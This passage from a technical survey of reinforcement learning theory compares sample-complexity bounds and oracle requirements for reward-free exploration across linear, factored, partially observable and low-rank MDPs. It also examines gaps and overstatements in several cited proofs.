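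Chen and colleagues describe the relaxed problem as a linear program, but maximizing a sum of absolute values takes a separate linear program for each pattern of signs, so up to 2^d programs, or about a billion for 30 features. Maximizing the largest coordinate in absolute value would take only 2d programs, and like the sum, it is within a factor of √d of the Euclidean length. They offer no relaxation for their second algorithm, which searches over policies, models and rewards together. Their optimal rate for linear mixture MDPs therefore describes how much data is needed, but they give no efficient algorithm that achieves it.

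### Linear MDPs and planners tied to the data

*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gave the first efficient reward-free algorithm for linear MDPs. The uncertainty at a state and action is u = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with the features φ(s, a) in place of φ_V. The agent can compute u directly, without searching over V. It explores with a reward of u/H and stores every transition. When given a reward, the agent works backwards from the last step, fitting the next step's values to the features by least squares, adding the bonus u and capping the result at H. The algorithm takes d³H⁶/ε² episodes and covers every reward that is linear in the features.

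The planning phase is a specific procedure that needs the data, and another planner could not simply replace it. The regression does imply an estimated distribution for each state and action, which is a weighted combination of the recorded next states. But some weights can be negative, and forcing the estimates to be valid probability distributions is harder than in a mixture model, because the unknowns are d functions of the next state.

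Later work has reduced the bound step by step. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues use u instead of u/H as the exploration reward, which lowers the bound by a factor of H², to d³H⁴/ε².

The third factor of d comes from the dependence between the regression data and the value function to which the agent fits them. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, explore each step separately, so that the values for step h+1 are independent of the data at step h. They also sort feature directions by how easily the agent can reach them, and accept more uncertainty where a visit is unlikely. Their bound is

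d²H⁵/ε² + d^4.5 H⁶/ε.

They base the claim in their title on a proof that d²H²/ε² episodes are necessary even if the agent knows the reward. The hardest problems in that proof have a continuous range of actions, one for every point on a sphere in d dimensions. The claim concerns the worst case over all linear MDPs. Finite MDPs are linear MDPs with d = SA, but they need only about SA/ε² episodes when the reward is known, ignoring H. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for finitely many actions, but takes time exponential in d for infinitely many.

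*Towards Minimax Optimal Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs* (Hu, Chen and Huang, 2023) appears to give the best known rate, d²H⁴/ε². Its regression gives less weight to observations with a high estimated variance. Its exploration bonus is large enough to keep the values computed during exploration above those computed later in planning, so the rate depends only on the smaller planning bonus. The paper also raises the lower bound to d²H³/ε², which leaves a factor of H between the two bounds. The planner again needs the regression estimates, the matrix Λ and a bonus.

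The table uses 30 features, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, and shows leading terms without constants or logarithms.

| Result | Environment | Leading term | Episodes | What the planner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, basic | Linear mixture | d²H⁴/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ | A valid model |
| Chen and colleagues, refined | Linear mixture | d²H³/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ | A valid model |
| Wang and colleagues | Linear MDP | d³H⁶/ε² | 4 × 10¹³ | The data and a bonus |
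| Chen and colleagues, appendix | Linear MDP | d³H⁴/ε² | 10¹¹ | The data and a bonus |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Linear MDP | d²H⁵/ε² | 7 × 10¹⁰ | The data and a bonus |
| Hu and colleagues | Linear MDP | d²H⁴/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ | Regression estimates, Λ and a bonus |

The leading term in Wagenmaker and colleagues' bound is misleading here, because the second term is about 10¹⁵ and stays larger than the first until ε falls to about 10⁻⁵.

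Two papers extend these results. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces linear features with kernels, which can represent nonlinear functions. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a method that needs d²H⁵/ε² episodes but collects them in only about H batches.

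### When only the optimal values are linear

Linear MDPs require features that encode the environment's transitions. A weaker assumption requires only that the optimal action values for the reward revealed after exploration be linear in the features. Wang and colleagues prove that under this assumption, reward-free exploration takes a number of episodes exponential in H, even if the environment is deterministic.

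In this construction, the agent moves down a known binary tree. At the bottom, only one of the 2^(H−2) state-action pairs leads to a good state, and the agent doesn't know which. In the good state, one of two actions leads to a final reward of 0.5. After exploration, the agent receives the reward function, which reveals the path to the good state but not which of the two actions to take there. An agent that never visited the good state has to guess, and it loses 0.5 half of the time. With fewer than 2^H/100 episodes, the agent has at least a 90% chance of never having visited the good state. For H = 50, this threshold is about 10¹³ episodes.

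The features don't help because each state-action pair in the tree has its own feature vector, almost perpendicular to the others at the same level. A space whose dimension is polynomial in H can contain exponentially many such vectors. The optimal values are exactly linear in the features, with coefficients at each step equal to half the feature vector of the best pair, but the features carry no information about where actions lead.

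If the agent knew the reward from the beginning, it could follow the reward to the good state and try both actions. A polynomial number of episodes is enough for deterministic environments of this kind. A simulator also makes the problem polynomial, even without the reward, because the agent can query the good state without first finding it.

### Linear features with a simulator

With a simulator, the plug-in method extends to linear transitions, as Cui and Yang (2020), in *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?*, show for discounted problems. They sample only at d chosen state-action pairs, called anchors, and compute every other row of P̂ as a combination of the anchors' estimated rows. They assume that the features of every pair are a weighted average of the anchors' features, with nonnegative weights. P̂ is then automatically a valid model, and a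 planner with error ε_opt returns a policy within ε + 3ε_opt/(1−γ) of optimal after

d/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, up to logarithms, for ε up to 1/√(1−γ). In the earlier example with a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the tabular rate was 10¹⁰ samples. With 100 anchors, it falls to 100,000. Wang, Yan and Fan also proved this rate for the plug-in method in 2021, and showed that Q-learning needs d/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples.

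The absorbing-state proof for finite MDPs doesn't carry over directly, because the draws at one anchor affect rows throughout the state space. Cui and Yang copy the estimated model, replace one anchor's row with its true row, and adjust each pair's reward by u times that anchor's weight in the pair. For the right number u, the copy has the same values as the estimated model, so those values again depend on the anchor's draws only through a single number.

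Without the assumption on anchors, some weights are negative. Suppose a row is 1.5 times one anchor's row minus 0.5 times another's, and the two anchors lead to some state with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. The row's true probability for that state is zero, so a small sampling error can make the estimate negative. Cui and Yang prove that such estimates can be invalid with probability above one third at every large sample size. An optimal policy may then not exist, and different planners may return very different policies. Value iteration still works with a number of samples linear in d, but its bound has a higher, unspecified power of the horizon, and every other planner would need its own proof.

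Real features rarely give an exactly linear model. If the true rows differ from linear ones by up to ξ in total variation, Cui and Yang's bound on the loss grows by 16√ξ/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.001 this is about 50, which is uninformative because no value exceeds 10. The simulation lemma gives a much tighter bound. The anchors' true rows define an exactly linear MDP, to which the plug-in theorem applies, and the difference between this MDP and the real environment adds at most 4γξ/(1−γ)² to the loss, or 0.36 in this example.

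## Factored and partially observed processes, where planning itself is hard

Linear features are one way to describe a huge environment with few numbers. Another is to split the state into variables that each depend on only a few others. Suppose a factory has 30 machines in a loop, each either working or broken. Whether a machine works at the next step depends on its own condition, its two neighbours' conditions, and which of four actions the operator takes. The factory has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion, and its full transition table would have about 5 × 10¹⁸ entries. But each machine needs only one probability for each combination of the 8 possible conditions of itself and its neighbours with the 4 actions, so 30 × 8 × 4 = 960 probabilities describe the whole factory.

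This is an example of a factored MDP. Its transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = Π P_i(s′_i | s[Z_i], a), multiplying over the variables i = 1, …, m,

where Z_i, the scope of variable i, lists the few variables that influence it, and s[Z_i] gives their current values. The reward is a sum of terms that also depend on only a few variables each. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, represent the scopes as a dynamic Bayesian network, a graph with an arrow from each variable to the next-step variables it influences.

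### Little data, but hard planning

Every step in the factory provides a sample for all 30 machines at once. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, show that the error in the next-state distribution is at most the sum of the errors in the local tables, because replacing one true factor with its estimate changes that distribution by at most the factor's error. With 100,000 samples for each of a machine's 32 combinations of neighbourhood and action, its estimated distribution is off by about 0.003, so the total absolute error for the factory is at most about 0.1. Collecting these samples would take 3.2 million steps if all combinations were equally common. An agent that ignored the structure would need over 4 billion steps to try every action once in every state.

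Planning doesn't become easier in the same way. The operator can take only one action at a time, so the best choice may depend on the condition of every machine. Trouble can spread by one machine per step, so any machine can affect any other within 15 steps. The optimal values therefore don't generally split into small pieces, and value iteration has to store a separate value for each of the billion states. One straightforward sweep would take about 15 years at ten billion multiplications per second. A system with 300 machines would have 9,600 probabilities to learn and about 10⁹⁰ states to plan for.

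Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that deciding whether a successful plan exists in a compactly described environment is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. If plans may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm very unlikely. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) showed in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that finding a policy within a fixed amount of optimal is also EXPTIME-hard for compactly described MDPs. Even evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is complete for PP, a class at least as hard as NP (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998, *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*).

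*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) shows that in some factored MDPs, good policies are not just hard to find but have no short description, assuming that small circuits can't solve every PSPACE problem. Every such problem has an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power and a source of random bits questions an all-powerful prover. Allender and colleagues make the verifier's memory the state and the prover's answers the actions, with a reward if the verifier accepts. The MDP is factored because each bit of the memory depends on only a few bits from the step before. A good policy is a strategy for convincing the verifier. If a small circuit could compute it, another small circuit could simulate the whole conversation and solve the original problem. The result covers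 neural networks and other standard ways of representing a policy, even for policies that earn only a polynomially small fraction of the optimal reward.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) proves a related result for a broad class of MDPs. Small constant-depth circuits can compute the transitions and rewards of these MDPs, but a constant-depth circuit for the optimal Q-function must be exponentially large.

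These are worst-case results, and many factored MDPs are easier. Guestrin and colleagues approximate the value function by a weighted sum of simple functions, each involving a few variables. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (Deng, Devic and Juba, 2022) gives a polynomial-time learning algorithm that needs no planning oracle if the value function is exactly such a sum and the simple functions fit the factored structure well. Most theorists instead assume a planning oracle and study how much data the agent needs.

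### Keeping the model factored

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, Kearns and Koller (1999) assume a "black box" for approximate planning and count each call to it as one step of computation. They describe their result as a reduction of learning to planning.

Kearns and Koller's algorithm extends E3, which merges all insufficiently explored states into one absorbing state. In the factory, the agent could never visit most states often enough to count them as known, so they track which local probabilities are known instead. They also give each machine a third condition, "wandering", which preserves the factored form that the planner may rely on. A machine starts wandering when its next condition depends on a probability the agent doesn't yet know well, and it stays in that condition forever. The agent plans with a penalty for wandering when it exploits and a reward for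 wandering when it explores.

The number of steps is polynomial in the number of local probabilities and in the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the process. Kearns and Koller point out that the mixing time can be exponential in the number of variables.

Osband and Van Roy gave the first near-optimal regret bounds for factored MDPs, for two algorithms that need different planners. Posterior sampling needs only an ordinary planner, but its guarantee holds on average over the prior. UCRL-Factored has a guarantee for every environment, but its planner must find a near-optimal policy for the most favourable model in a confidence set. Searching that set as UCRL2 does would require ranking the factory's billion states by value before each sweep.

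### Optimism with an ordinary planner

Xu and Tewari (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, replace the search over models with extra actions in a single model. In their algorithm, DORL, the planner chooses a target state along with each real action. For each variable, DORL lowers every estimated probability by its margin of error and adds the total removed to the probability of the variable's value in the target state. For example, if a variable has three possible values with estimated probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and margins (0.1, 0.05, 0.05), and the target is the second value, the probabilities become (0.4, 0.45, 0.15). DORL also adds a bonus for uncertainty to each reward.

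The result is one larger factored MDP in which each machine's next condition also depends on its own part of the target, so the factory's 960 probabilities become 1,920. An ordinary planner for factored MDPs can solve this model, and the agent carries out only the real part of each chosen action. Xu and Tewari call such an algorithm oracle-efficient because it calls the planner only a polynomial number of times. DORL makes at most about √(3LT) calls in T steps, where L is the largest number of combinations in any local table. In the factory, L is 32, so 100 million steps take up to about 98,000 calls.

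The published proof that this model is optimistic has a gap. It uses the most valuable state as the target for every variable at once, which can lower the value. Suppose two machines are worth 1 if both work, 0.9 if both are broken and 0 otherwise, and each works with probability 0.1. The average value is about 0.74. If the margins of error allow each probability to shift by 0.05, shifting both toward working lowers the average to 0.67, because the machines are more often in different conditions. Shifting both toward broken raises it to 0.81. The proof can be repaired by choosing the target for one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. No such choice lowers the value, so some target state always gives an optimistic model, and the regret bound still holds.

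Xu and Tewari study an agent that never restarts, and compare its reward with the best long-run average. They prove a regret bound of

D (l + m√W) √(LT),

ignoring logarithms, for DORL and, on average over the prior, for posterior sampling. Here l is the number of reward terms, m the number of variables and W the largest number of values a variable can take. The diameter D is the longest expected time that the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest policy. With a single variable, the bound reduces to UCRL2's DS√(AT). For the factory, with one reward term per machine, the factor multiplying D√T is about 410, compared with 2 × 10⁹ for UCRL2.

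But D can cancel this gain. If every machine's condition were an independent coin flip at each step, reaching one particular pattern would take about a billion steps on average, even though the operator would have nothing to control. Xu and Tewari give an example with two counters, each easy to learn on its own, where D is infinite. At every step, each counter moves one place forwards or backwards around a circle of four numbers, so whether their sum is odd or even never changes, and half of the combined states can't be reached from the other half.

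They therefore propose the factored span Q, which is the sum, over all variables, of how much the long-run value can change when only that variable changes. Their algorithm FSRL has regret of about Q√(WLT), but it must find the most favourable model among those with a small enough factored span, which an ordinary planner can't do.

In Xu and Tewari's 2020 simulations, DORL and posterior sampling had lower regret than a factored version of R-max. The task was to keep networks of four or seven computers running, using an approximate planner based on Guestrin and colleagues' work. These networks have only 16 or 128 states if each computer is either working or failed, so exact planning would have been easy. Xu and Tewari also reduced the constant in DORL's margins of error from 18 to 0.03 by tuning, which made the main term of the margins about 24 times smaller than the theorem requires.

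### Learning which variables interact

All of these algorithms need to know the scopes in advance. The algorithm in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) needs only an upper limit on the scopes' size. If three machines determine what happens to a fourth, taking more machines into account should change the estimated probabilities only by sampling noise. The agent discards any candidate scope for which adding machines changes the estimates by more than that. It may keep a wrong scope, but only while that scope's predictions stay close to those of the right one.

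Each machine in the factory has 4,060 possible scopes of three machines, so the whole factory has about 10¹⁰⁸ possible structures. Rosenberg and Mansour avoid calling the planner for each structure by letting it choose the scopes as part of its action. But a machine's next condition could then depend on any of the others, so the model is no longer factored with small scopes. They solve this by dividing each step into about log₂ n + 2 shorter ones, where n is the number of variables including the action, which makes about seven in the factory. The extra steps copy the selected variables to fixed places by repeatedly choosing between two candidates, so no variable depends on more than a few others.

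The method's regret bound is much larger because the agent compares every candidate scope with every other. For the factory, the bound is more than 10,000 times as large as DORL's, even if the agent knows that the operator's action affects every machine. Reaching the same average shortfall would then take over 100 million times as much data. The method worked much better in an experiment with four servers in a ring, where it eliminated the wrong scopes and had regret similar to that of UCRL-Factored, which was given the structure.

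Rosenberg and Mansour also require less of the oracle. DORL chooses a target state along with each action, which gives the factory about 4 billion combined actions, but almost all existing approximate planners require a small number of actions. A second version of the algorithm chooses the real action first and then the target for each variable in its own short step. In the factory, the planner chooses among at most four options at a time, although each real step becomes 32 short ones. The planner can use the outcome for one machine when choosing the target for the next, which makes the model more optimistic. The regret bound stays similar because the real action is fixed before any target is chosen.

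Rosenberg and Mansour also prove that regret must be at least of order √(m W^k A T / log m) on some factored MDPs with m variables and scopes of about k variables. An algorithm that Chen, Hu, Li and Wang published in 2021 matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, but it takes exponential time. Rosenberg and Mansour leave open whether an oracle-efficient algorithm can achieve the same regret.

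### When the planner is only approximate

Under posterior sampling or UCRL-Factored, a planner with error ε_opt adds at most ε_opt to each episode's shortfall, so the average shortfall levels off near ε_opt. To keep it falling, Osband and Van Roy require the planner's error to be at most √(H/k) in episode k, which adds at most 2√T to the regret after T steps. With H = 20, the error must be at most about 0.0045 in the millionth episode.

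The theorem is therefore robust to planning errors, but Lusena and colleagues' result implies that no efficient planner can guarantee a fixed ε_opt on every factored MDP. Planners built on simple functions are accurate only if those functions fit the optimal values of the real environment and of every sampled or optimistic model the agent solves. A poor fit can also interfere with exploration, because if the planner overlooks a route to unfamiliar states, the agent doesn't go there and never collects the data that might have improved the plan.

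Kearns and Koller measure the planner's error as a fraction ρ of the optimal reward. Their claim that this error only slows learning seems too strong, as does their theorem, which guarantees a policy within ε of optimal for any ε. Their own calculation for exploitation guarantees only a fraction 1 − ρ of nearly optimal reward, and once the agent knows the whole model, more data can't reduce the error of the planner it still depends on. Xu and Tewari prove their bound only for an exact planner and support the use of an approximate one only with simulations.

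### Hidden states

Planning can also be hard in a small environment if the agent can't see the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation o with probability O_h(o | s), where s is the hidden state at step h. A good policy may depend on everything the agent has done and seen. With 4 actions, 10 possible observations and 20 steps, there are about 3 × 10³⁰ possible histories by the last step.

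The agent can summarise its history as a belief, the probability of each hidden state given its past actions and observations, and update it by Bayes' rule. Beliefs vary continuously, so value iteration can't list them one by one. Lusena and colleagues show that, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a finite-horizon policy whose value is within a constant factor of optimal. They also cite a 1999 proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that the corresponding infinite-horizon problem is uncomputable. These results hold even when the planner has the complete transition table.

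Learning can also take exponentially many episodes. If the observations reveal nothing and only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the agent has to try the sequences one by one. Theorists therefore assume that the observations are informative. Even then, earlier algorithms needed oracles stronger than an ordinary planner, such as one that finds the highest value any policy achieves in any POMDP from a large set of candidates.

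Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, avoid such oracles for what they call observable POMDPs. For any two beliefs b and b′, the resulting distributions of observations must satisfy

‖O_h b − O_h b′‖₁ ≥ λ ‖b − b′‖₁,

where the norm adds up absolute differences and λ > 0 is a constant. (They write γ for λ.) A sensor that correctly reports whether a machine works 80% of the time has λ = 0.6, and one that reports at random has λ = 0.

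In an observable POMDP, old information soon has little effect on the belief about the current state. Suppose two operators watch the same sensor on a machine whose condition doesn't change. One is initially 50% sure that the machine works, and the other is 99% sure. After ten readings, eight of them "broken", their probabilities that it works are about 0.02% and 2.4%. Golowich and colleagues proved in an earlier paper that the last L actions and observations are generally enough to approximate the belief, on average over the histories a policy produces. The POMDP can therefore be approximated by an MDP whose states are these short histories. This MDP has about (OA)^L states, where O is the number of possible observations, and value iteration can solve it.

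### Exploring states the agent cannot see

The agent still has to learn the transition probabilities of this MDP. To estimate them at step h, it needs a policy that has a fair chance of being in each reachable hidden state L steps earlier. It then takes random actions and records the observations that follow. But it can't tell which hidden states it has visited, so it can't count visits or give itself a bonus for reaching rarely visited states.

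Golowich and colleagues use a barycentric spanner instead of optimism. Let O be the number of possible observations. For a given step, the agent selects O policies such that any other policy's distribution of observations is a weighted sum of the selected policies' distributions, with weights between −2 and 2. Observability ensures that different distributions of hidden states produce different distributions of observations, so the same weights also apply to the hidden states. If some policy reaches a hidden state with probability p, the selected policies' probabilities of reaching it add up to at least p/2, so choosing one of them at random reaches it with probability at least p/(2O). When the agent has to estimate the distributions, Golowich and colleagues guarantee a probability of at least p/(4O²), which is p/400 for ten observations.

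To find the spanner, the agent solves about O² log O planning problems by value iteration in its current estimate of the short-history MDP. The reward in each problem depends only on the observation at that step.

That estimate may be wrong where the agent has explored too little, and errors at early steps could grow exponentially over later ones. The full algorithm, BaSeCAMP, therefore re-estimates every step in each round:

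1. It estimates the short-history MDP using a mixture of all exploration policies found so far.
2. It computes a new spanner for each step and adds the resulting policies to the mixture.
3. After slightly more than SH rounds, it computes an optimal policy for every estimated model, tests these policies in the real environment and returns the best.

In each round, either the mixture already covers all hidden states that matter, or the new policies reach some hidden state at a step where the mixture had rarely visited it. The second case can happen at most SH times, so at least one of the estimated models is accurate.

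BaSeCAMP finds a policy within ε of optimal using at most (OA)^(CL) episodes and a similar amount of time, ignoring the dependence on the failure probability, where C is a constant and

L = min { log(HSO/(ελ))/λ⁴, log²(HSO/(ελ))/λ² }.

This is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only as a power of a logarithm when λ is fixed. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, planning in a known observable POMDP already takes quasi-polynomial time. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial number of episodes is enough.

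The bound is far from practical. With 10 hidden states, 10 observations, 4 actions, 20 steps, λ = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives L ≈ 80 even with all constants set to 1. That is four times the length of an episode, so the approximation is no better than listing all 3 × 10³⁰ complete histories.

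## Large observation spaces and the replacement of planning by regression

Unlike an agent with an unreliable sensor, a robot that navigates by camera can identify the room it is in from a single image. But there are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the robot has to learn which ones belong to the same room while it is still exploring.

Theorists model this as a Block MDP. The environment moves among a small number S of hidden states, and each hidden state generates observations at random. No two hidden states can generate the same observation, so a function φ⋆, the decoder, maps every observation to its hidden state. The agent doesn't know φ⋆, but it has a class Φ of candidates that includes φ⋆, such as the functions a certain neural network can represent. If the agent knew φ⋆, it could replace each image with a room number and use the methods for finite MDPs.

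The number of episodes an agent needs depends on log|Φ| and not on the number of possible images. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, log|Φ| is about 22 million. But early algorithms had to check the candidates in Φ one by one, and here there are 2^32,000,000 of them. Theorists therefore assume an oracle that searches the class, on the grounds that training neural networks works well in practice. They then have to decide which search problem the oracle solves and whether the agent also needs a planner.

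### Low-rank MDPs

In a low-rank MDP, as in a linear MDP, the transition probability is a sum of d terms φ_i(s, a) μ_i(s′), but the agent knows neither the features φ nor the components μ. It has a class Θ of candidate pairs (φ, μ) that contains the true one.

Every Block MDP is a low-rank MDP with d at most S. Here φ_i(s, a) is the probability that the next hidden state is i, and μ_i(s′) is the probability that hidden state i generates the observation s′. The converse is false. If the online shop with two types of visitor no longer knows how its pages and offers attract each type, its problem is a low-rank MDP with d = 2. But both types may click on the same page, so a page doesn't reveal the type, and the two types can't be the hidden states of a Block MDP. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) proves that some low-rank MDPs with d = 2 need as many hidden states as observations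 when written as Block MDPs.

They also show why the agent needs the class Θ. Suppose there are M images, each with its own correct action that leads to a reward. There are only two outcomes, so d = 2, but an agent that knows nothing about how images relate to correct actions has to learn them one by one. After M/2 episodes, it has at least a 1/8 chance of returning a policy that is at least 1/8 worse than optimal.

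### Exploring with learned features

FLAMBE, short for "Feature Learning And Model-Based Exploration", prepares for every reward by alternating between fitting a model and planning in it:

1. For each step h, the agent follows its current exploration policy up to that step, takes a uniformly random action and records the transition. It does this many times.
2. A maximum-likelihood oracle finds the pair (φ̂, μ̂) in Θ that makes all the transitions recorded so far most probable.
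3. The agent plans in the fitted model to find policies that cover the learned features, and these policies, each followed by a random action, become the next exploration policy.

For step 3, the agent starts with Σ equal to the identity matrix. It finds the policy that maximises the expected value of φ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̂ at one step, adds that policy's average φ̂φ̂ᵀ to Σ, and repeats until no policy's expected value exceeds a threshold. If φ̂ indicated which of d hidden states came next, the reward for a state would be 1/(1 + n), where n is the expected number of visits by the policies found so far. Each new policy would therefore favour the states that earlier policies visited least.

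This is an ordinary reward in a known model, so an ordinary planner can maximise it. Agarwal and colleagues run an existing algorithm for linear MDPs inside the fitted model, which takes polynomial time if the agent can draw samples from the model. (They assume a second oracle for the sampling.)

The proof has to show that a model fitted to the exploration data is also accurate under other policies. The state at step h is drawn from a mixture of the components μ, weighted by the features at step h−1. The model's average error at step h is therefore linear in the true features one step earlier, and data that cover every direction of those features limit the error for every policy. The agent can't observe the true features, and the learned ones may be wrong even when the model is accurate. FLAMBE therefore covers the learned features two steps earlier and then acts at random. Either this covers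 the true features well, or it leads the agent to states where the model is still inaccurate, which can happen only a limited number of times.

In the end, the model's predictions for the next state are off by at most ε in total variation, on average over the states that any policy visits. The number of episodes is

H²²d⁷A⁹ log|Θ|/ε¹⁰.

Agarwal and colleagues reduce this to H¹¹d⁵A⁵ log|Θ|/ε³ when the features are probabilities of d hidden variables, as in a Block MDP.

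### From the tenth power of 1/ε to the second

FLAMBE collects a large batch of data with each exploration policy before it fits the next model. Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, use the same oracles with much less data. Their algorithm, Rep-UCB, learns for one known reward and updates its policy after very little new data. It adds a bonus proportional to √(φ̂ᵀΛ̂⁻¹φ̂), as in linear MDPs, but recomputes Λ̂ whenever it fits new features φ̂. Because the features may be wrong, the bonus at a single state may be too small, but Uehara and colleagues prove that the *expected sum* of the bonuses still gives nearly optimistic values.

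*Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to reward-free exploration. Its algorithm, RAFFLE, plans for the bonus alone, much as RF-UCRL does in finite MDPs. It caps the computed values at the largest possible total reward, which saves a factor of H², and stops once no policy can collect much bonus. The saved model is then used for every later reward.

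The table uses d = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 1, with rewards of up to 1 per step, and omits log|Θ|. For FLAMBE, ε is the model error, set to 0.1. Cheng and colleagues' lower bound is stated for a total reward of at most 1, so the equivalent ε is also 0.1.

| Result | Bound, in episodes | In the example | Rewards covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE, 2020 | H²²d⁷A⁹/ε¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | every reward |
| Rep-UCB, 2021 | H⁷d⁴A²/ε² | 2 × 10¹² | one known reward |
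| RAFFLE, 2023 | H⁵d²A(d² + A)/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ | every reward |
| Lower bound of Cheng and colleagues | HdA/ε² | 4 × 10⁴ | any |

The lower bound shows that having to learn the features can increase the number of episodes an agent needs. An agent that knows the features can learn about all the actions by trying d actions with linearly independent features, but an agent that doesn't know them may have to try all A. With the total reward capped at 1, Wang and colleagues' algorithm for known features needs d³H⁴/ε² episodes, which is fewer than the lower bound once A is larger than about d²H³.

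Algorithms that rely on oracles also seem to need more data. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2017 algorithm called OLIVE needs only d²H³A/ε² episodes, or 4 × 10⁷ in the example, but it has to enumerate the candidate functions.

### Pricing oracles in calls to supervised learning

FLAMBE, Rep-UCB and RAFFLE all plan in the fitted model. In *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) study how much computation this takes if supervised learning is the only operation the agent can assume is available. Their basic oracle receives examples from some distribution and a class of functions, and returns a function whose expected loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible. They build three other oracles from this one, assuming that the model is known and has low rank.

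Computing the values of one given policy (policy evaluation) takes a single call. The agent draws a random step and a state-action pair from a fixed distribution ρ, simulates the policy to the end of the episode and records the total reward. The average total is the policy's Q-value. A least-squares fit recovers it because it equals the known reward plus a linear function of the features. A margin of ε²/H is small enough.

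Planning takes H calls, one for each step of a backward pass. At each step, the agent fits the maximum over actions of the values already computed for the next step. An error in those values can grow by a factor of AC with each step back, where C measures how much more often transitions lead to some state-action pair than ρ samples it. The factor A appears because the maximum may fall on the action with the largest error. The growth compounds over the episode, so the margin has to be about ε²/(AC)^(2H).

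Constrained planning finds the highest optimal value over a set of plausible models, as UCRL2 does in finite MDPs. Huang and colleagues lay a fine grid of about 2^(d²) points over the models and solve a planning problem at every point that fits the data.

| Task | Calls to supervised learning | Margin per call | With d = H = C = 10, A = 4, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | 1 | ε²/H | 1 call at 10⁻³ |
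| Planning | H | ε²/(AC)^(2H) | 10 calls at 10⁻³⁴ |
| Constrained planning | 2^(d²) × H | ε²/(AC)^(2H) | 10³¹ calls at 10⁻³⁴ |

These are the requirements of the best reductions known to Huang and colleagues. They don't prove that planning is hard, and the paper lists lower bounds for these oracles as an open problem.

This result is probably a misleading guide to how hard planning is. Agarwal and colleagues and Uehara and colleagues state that planning in a known low-rank model takes polynomial time. Their planner explores within the model, drawing simulated data from the states its own policies reach instead of relying on a fixed ρ. Huang and colleagues also require more than a planning oracle usually provides. Their oracle must return accurate optimal values throughout ρ, whereas FLAMBE only needs a policy that does well from the starting state.

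### An actor-critic algorithm

An actor-critic method alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Huang and colleagues' version, Opt-AC, uses policy evaluation as its only oracle apart from model fitting. It learns for one known reward, and each round has four stages:

1. Fit a model by maximum likelihood to all the data so far.
2. Compute a bonus from the learned features and add it to the reward.
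3. Work backwards from the last step. At each step, evaluate the actions in the fitted model, assuming that the agent then follows the policy already chosen for later steps, and pick the best action. The computed values never exceed the number of steps remaining.
4. Play H−1 episodes with the new policy. In each one, switch to random actions for two consecutive steps, starting at a different step each time, and record what happens.

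After the last round, the agent returns one of its policies at random.

Stage 3 is effectively planning. It uses dynamic programming, choosing each action assuming the agent will take the best later actions, and the resulting policy is nearly as good in the fitted model as any policy that ρ covers. It improves on the planner in the table by simulating the later policy to the end of the episode, so that errors from different steps add up instead of multiplying. A margin of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per regression is then enough in the example with ε = 1. Opt-AC therefore shows that evaluation calls can replace a planning oracle, and it gives another reason to doubt that planning needs a margin of 10⁻³⁴.

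The number of episodes is

H⁵d³A² log|Θ|/ε²,

or about 2 × 10⁹ in the example without the logarithm. Huang and colleagues present this as an improvement on RAFFLE by a factor of d, but they round RAFFLE's d²A(d² + A) up to d⁴A² first. Compared with the original bound, the improvement is a factor of 2.6 in the example. With more than about d + 1 actions, RAFFLE's bound is smaller, and it covers every reward. The gain comes from a smaller bonus, proportional to √A where RAFFLE has √(d² + A), which a more careful analysis of the recorded pairs of steps makes possible.

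Huang and colleagues quote the lower bound HdA/ε² without converting it to their own reward convention. The usual conversion would give H³dA/ε², leaving a gap of H²d²A.

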